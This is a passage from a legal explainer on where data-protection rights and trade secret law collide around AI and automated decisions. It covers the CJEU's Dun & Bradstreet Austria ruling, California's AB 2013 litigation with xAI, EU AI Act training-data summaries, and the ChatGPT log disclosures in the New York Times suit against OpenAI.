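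If the company refused or gave an incomplete answer, Rodríguez Mestre could complain to the Danish data protection authority for free. The company would then have to show that it had complied with the law, whereas in a trade secret case the researcher has to show that the company did something wrong.

The GDPR does not usually apply where Buckmaster lives, and the DTSA gives him no right of access. Some American states let residents request their personal data from companies, but as a New Yorker, he cannot rely on California's law. He can export his own chats, but he wants the records of OpenAI's training.

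A person can claim compensation under the GDPR for harm caused by unlawful processing, and a trade secret holder can claim compensation for lost value, but neither law deals with credit, and no court would use either to name someone as a discoverer. A *Nature* editorial on 16 September urged AI companies to work with scientists on a transparent way to recognise contributions, according to 张.

Some scientists have changed how they use AI instead. Sandra Laurentino, who studies reproduction at the University of Münster, now uses AI only to check code for errors, and first replaces the names of variables and parameters with generic labels. Samuel Mehr, a cognitive scientist at the University of Auckland, has banned students in his laboratory from uploading protected information to commercial models. Such rules also help a laboratory show that it took reasonable measures.

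A researcher's ideas can also reach a provider through other people. Funders such as the Wellcome Trust forbid reviewers to upload confidential grant applications to AI models. If a reviewer broke that rule, it would be clearer whom to hold responsible than in Buckmaster's case, because the reviewer owed the applicant a duty of confidence and would have breached it by uploading the application. The applicant would still have to find out about the upload.

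Research POP advises scientists to record their AI use outside the provider's platform. Dated drafts and saved transcripts would show what a researcher knew and shared before a company announced its result, though they would not prove that the company used the researcher's work.

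## Where privacy rights and trade secrets conflict

A wholesaler's list of named customers or a hospital chain's patient database can be both personal data and a trade secret. Privacy law and trade secret law mostly agree about outsiders, because a thief who copies the wholesaler's list wrongs both the customers and the wholesaler. The two laws conflict when someone on the list asks to see their entry or have it removed.

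Suppose Marta runs a café in Graz under her own name. Under the GDPR she can ask her wholesaler for a copy of her data, including the prices she pays and any notes the sales team made about her, such as "will switch for 5%". She can show the copy to a competing wholesaler, and in some cases she can have the data she supplied sent directly to that competitor. The wholesaler would prefer to hide every entry from competitors and keep it for as long as it is useful, but the GDPR requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need.

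A customer who requests their own data learns little about a secret list of 3,000 customers. The risk is greater when one person's data reveals a rule the company applies to everyone. For example, a patient whose records contain two kidney results and the matching doses could work out the simplified dosing formula of 4.2 milligrams per unit of clearance plus 60.

### The starting rule in Recital 63

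EU laws open with numbered recitals, which explain their purpose and guide judges but are not binding on their own. Under Recital 63 of the GDPR, the right of access should not harm the rights of others, "including trade secrets or intellectual property", but a company should not use this as a reason to withhold all information from the person.

Under a matching recital, the EU's trade secrets directive should not affect people's rights to see, correct or erase their data. Each law is meant to leave the other's protections in place, so neither has general priority.

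Recital 63 concerns access only. The GDPR has a separate list of exceptions to the right of erasure, such as a legal duty to keep the data, and trade secrecy is not on it. If the wholesaler has no legal basis left for holding Marta's entry, it cannot keep the entry just because the list is valuable. A hospital patient who requests erasure is less likely to succeed, since hospitals usually have to keep medical records for a set number of years.

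The recital leaves open how much a company may withhold and who decides. The EU's highest court had a chance to answer these questions in a dispute over an Austrian phone contract.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, called CK in the court papers. It relied on an automated credit assessment in which Dun & Bradstreet Austria concluded that she could not afford the contract.

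CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind its assessment of her. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had given her a score and said that it weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this information was not enough.

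The ruling was final, but CK got no further information. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, the city decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already complied. She appealed to a Vienna court, which appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give her. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the data used (such as her date of birth, address and sex) and the value assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted the company to disclose the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

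The Vienna court also noticed that the score Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK showed very good credit standing, which did not fit with an assessment that she couldn't pay €10 a month. The court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how much a company must reveal, and what happens if the answer contains a trade secret.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the claimant, CK, had a right to an explanation of an automated decision about her. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and the Court read this as covering the procedure and principles the company actually applied. The explanation must let CK understand which of her data the company used. A complex formula would not satisfy this duty, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested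 that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

Such an explanation might be that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for three years instead of eight months. It is more useful to her than an equation and reveals less of the trade secret.

An explanation can still give away a simple rule. Suppose the hospital chain let software set doses without a pharmacist's involvement, and told a patient with a clearance of 30 that his dose was 186 milligrams but would have been 228 at a clearance of 40. The dose rises by 42 milligrams over 10 units of clearance, or 4.2 per unit, and subtracting 30 times 4.2 from 186 gives the rule's fixed amount of 60 milligrams. A credit score with dozens of factors would be much harder to reconstruct from one customer's explanation, although a rival could collect explanations from many customers.

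#### Who weighs the secret

If a company believes that the information it owes someone contains a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then balances the interests and decides how much the person may see, so the company can no longer withhold information solely because it claims a trade secret.

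The ruling also set aside an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the GDPR requires case-by-case balancing and does not allow a national law to exclude access in this way.

The Court took this solution from its 2023 ruling in a Swedish dispute over a building contract, in which one side wanted to see a register of the workers on site. It had held that a judge may look at personal data before deciding how much to show the other side. The expert's list in CK's case raised a similar problem because it contained other people's scores, which are their personal data. CK's right to check her own score therefore conflicted with their privacy as well as with the company's secret.

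When a company gives its formula to the authority, the GDPR binds the authority's staff to professional secrecy, even after they leave. The trade secrets directive allows courts to let only a small group of people see documents and attend hearings, but this applies only in lawsuits about the misuse of a secret. CK's case was about data protection, so a court would need to find equivalent powers elsewhere in national law.

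The ruling applies only to decisions that are made entirely by automated means and significantly affect someone. The Court had already held, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score counts as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The ruling does not cover a pharmacist who checks the dose and makes up her own mind. The Court also gave no guidance on how valuable a secret must be to outweigh a person's interest in an explanation, and left that to the authorities and courts that weigh the two.

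### Disclosure of training data

Developers of AI models often treat their choice of training data as a trade secret, while the people whose data may be included want to know what the developers used. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. According to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide by the policy group CAIDP, the summary must cover the data's sources, types and intellectual property status, and whether the data include personal information.

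xAI sued to block the law in the last days of 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint as describing training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI argued that the law takes its property without compensation, which is the argument Monsanto made about its pesticide data, and that it forces the company to speak.

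In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, though he accepted that xAI had grounds to sue because California had not ruled out enforcing it against the company. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, he found the property claim too abstract. xAI needed to show that the information it would have to publish met the legal definition of a trade secret. It could have described its datasets to the judge under seal, without publishing them, much as Dun & Bradstreet must now do with its formula.

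The judge decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, which it needed to do to get emergency relief. He did not decide whether the law is constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker points out in *When Courts Become the Regulator*. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling his decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). In July a legal advocacy group and a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups filed a brief supporting California. CAIDP expected a ruling later in 2026.

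Both California and xAI can cite *Monsanto*. Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted while the law openly allowed disclosure. California passed AB 2013 in September 2024, so it can argue that developers who released systems after that knew what they would have to publish. But the law also covers systems released as far back as January 2022, including early versions of Grok. xAI can also point to a 2002 case in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette companies' ingredient lists public.

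The weakness in xAI's position is that the law requires little. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls it modest on its face. Another commentator, Julius Hattingh, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their training data summaries. This does not prove that xAI has no secrets to lose, but it suggests that a developer can write a summary general enough to protect its secrets.

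Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. According to a recital, the summary should be broad in scope instead of technically detailed, to take account of trade secrets, but should still help people such as copyright holders to enforce their rights. Under the European Commission's template of July 2025, providers are expected to name large public datasets and the main websites they collected text from. They are expected to provide much less information about data they licensed privately, where a list of suppliers could be useful to a competitor.

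Neither kind of summary would tell the pharmacist's patient whether a model had trained on his kidney results, or tell the hospital chain whether one had trained on its formula. The EU template does include a question about whether the provider trained on what users typed into its services. The answer would help the patient decide whether to make an access request and help the chain decide whether to pursue the matter through its lawyers.

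### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times suit

The New York Times and other news organisations accuse OpenAI of infringing their copyright, and wanted to see what ChatGPT had been telling its users. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats. Six days later the president of Spark Innovations, a software consultancy, asked to join the case. Bramble (2025), in *Motion to Intervene by Jason Bramble, President of Spark Innovations Corp*, said that the firm's logs contained trade secrets, source code and client work. He argued that neither side represented commercial users, and asked that anyone affected at least get notice and a chance to object.

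The judge turned him down because a company cannot appear in court without a lawyer. She also refused an individual user, Aidan Hunt, who feared that she would later order OpenAI to give users' chats to the news organisations. Wang's June 2025 *Order* dismissed this as speculation, since the records were only being kept. Less than five months later, she ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats, as Hunt had feared, though from a different set of records than the one he was worried about.

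The news organisations first asked for 120 million chat logs, but the two sides agreed on a sample of 20 million from tens of billions. They then disagreed about what to do with it. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only chats that contained the plaintiffs' work. The plaintiffs themselves estimated that such chats made up 0.001% to 0.006% of the total, or about 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI proposed using software to sort the rest by type, so that nobody would read them.

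In November 2025, a second *Order* (Wang, 2025) required OpenAI to produce the whole sample. Wang wrote that OpenAI had not explained why its "exhaustive de-identification" and the protective order, which limits what the parties may do with confidential material, were not enough to protect its users. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that unrelated chats were relevant because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with journalism.

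#### Business content in the sample

OpenAI objected that removing names was not enough. In a brief filed that December, OpenAI (2025) said its process "is not designed to scrub" private information that does not directly identify anyone, such as confidential source code and proprietary trading strategies. OpenAI had an interest in keeping the logs from its opponents, but it supported this point with two sworn declarations that it said nobody had contradicted.

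Stein relied on three safeguards, which protected the two kinds of information to different degrees.

| Safeguard | Patient in the pharmacist's note | Dosing formula |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller sample | Makes it unlikely that the note is included | The same |
| De-identification | Removes his name, though other details might identify him | No protection |
| Protective order | Limits who may read the note and what they may use it for | The same |

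Once a chat was in the sample, only the protective order protected its business content. The order is a fairly good safeguard for a trade secret. The lawyers and experts who receive the logs have a duty not to reveal them, so under *Monsanto* the disclosure should not by itself end trade secret protection. But the safeguard depends on everyone who reads the logs following the order.

De-identification may even have harmed owners of trade secrets. Once OpenAI had removed the names, nobody reading a chat could easily tell which company to warn. OpenAI would have found it almost impossible to meet Bramble's request for notice unless it kept a way to trace each chat back to its account.

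Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample covered chats from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded Enterprise, Edu and Business accounts and API customers. A hospital chain's official account under an enterprise contract was therefore outside the sample. Chats from its pharmacists' personal accounts could have been included, and the chain had no way to check those accounts.

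Stein ruled on the same day that Judge Tigar dismissed Trinidad's trade secret claim. OpenAI was arguing in one court that users' trading strategies deserved protection from the New York Times, and in the other that a user's business ideas had no protection against OpenAI. Both arguments can be legally correct, but the contrast is uncomfortable.

The Times had faced a similar problem and had successfully resisted handing over its own staff's chats with OpenAI's models, partly to protect its journalists' sources and work. Unlike Spark Innovations, it was a party to the case and could argue for its secrets in court.

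In July 2026, after Stein's ruling, the news organisations asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and hiding its ability to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, reported their claim that OpenAI had removed so much from the 20 million chats that the court called the sample unusable. If that is right, the editing damaged the evidence even though it wasn't designed to protect anyone's business secrets. The news organisations also said that OpenAI had built its own collection of about 78 million anonymised chats before the Times sued. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported that the publishers were still waiting in early November for a ruling on the main copyright questions.

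### The arguments for and against secrecy

The main argument for secrecy is that it protects investment. A credit agency that spends years refining its scoring would lose much of the benefit if every rejected customer could pass the formula to a rival. xAI makes the same argument about finding and selecting training data. The usual reply is that people affected by a decision rarely need the formula, and that a regulator can examine it in confidence. That approach works well for a complicated score, but less well for a simple one like the dosing formula, which a short explanation could reveal.

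Companies also argue that disclosure weakens security. A fraud detection system may stop working once fraudsters know what it looks for, and someone who knows exactly which small websites a model trains on could plant misleading text there. These are good reasons to withhold some details, but not all. Disclosing that a credit score depends on age, for example, creates little risk of manipulation, because few people can change their date of birth. If a customer's sex affects her score, she has a strong reason to find out, because the practice might be illegal discrimination.

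But people cannot challenge a decision if they don't know how it was made. The score CK received, for example, pointed to the opposite decision. Without more information, she could not tell whether the company had made a mistake about her, used a different score for the phone operator, or given her a misleading answer.

An authority can check whether the company applied its formula correctly, but it does not know CK's life and might not notice that the company had an old address for her or had confused her with someone of the same name. She needs to see her own data to find such errors, even if the company argues that the authority's review makes it unnecessary to show her anything secret. The Court treated access to that data as a separate right from the explanation.

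The Court's solution also takes time. CK had a final ruling in her favour in October 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still working out what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her. Few people would carry on that long over a €10 phone contract, so a company can gain a lot from a trade secret claim even if it eventually loses. Authorities could reduce that advantage by setting short deadlines for companies to hand over the disputed material. Companies could avoid most of these disputes by writing a plain explanation of a scoring system when they build it, and testing how much of the formula a rival could recover from that explanation.
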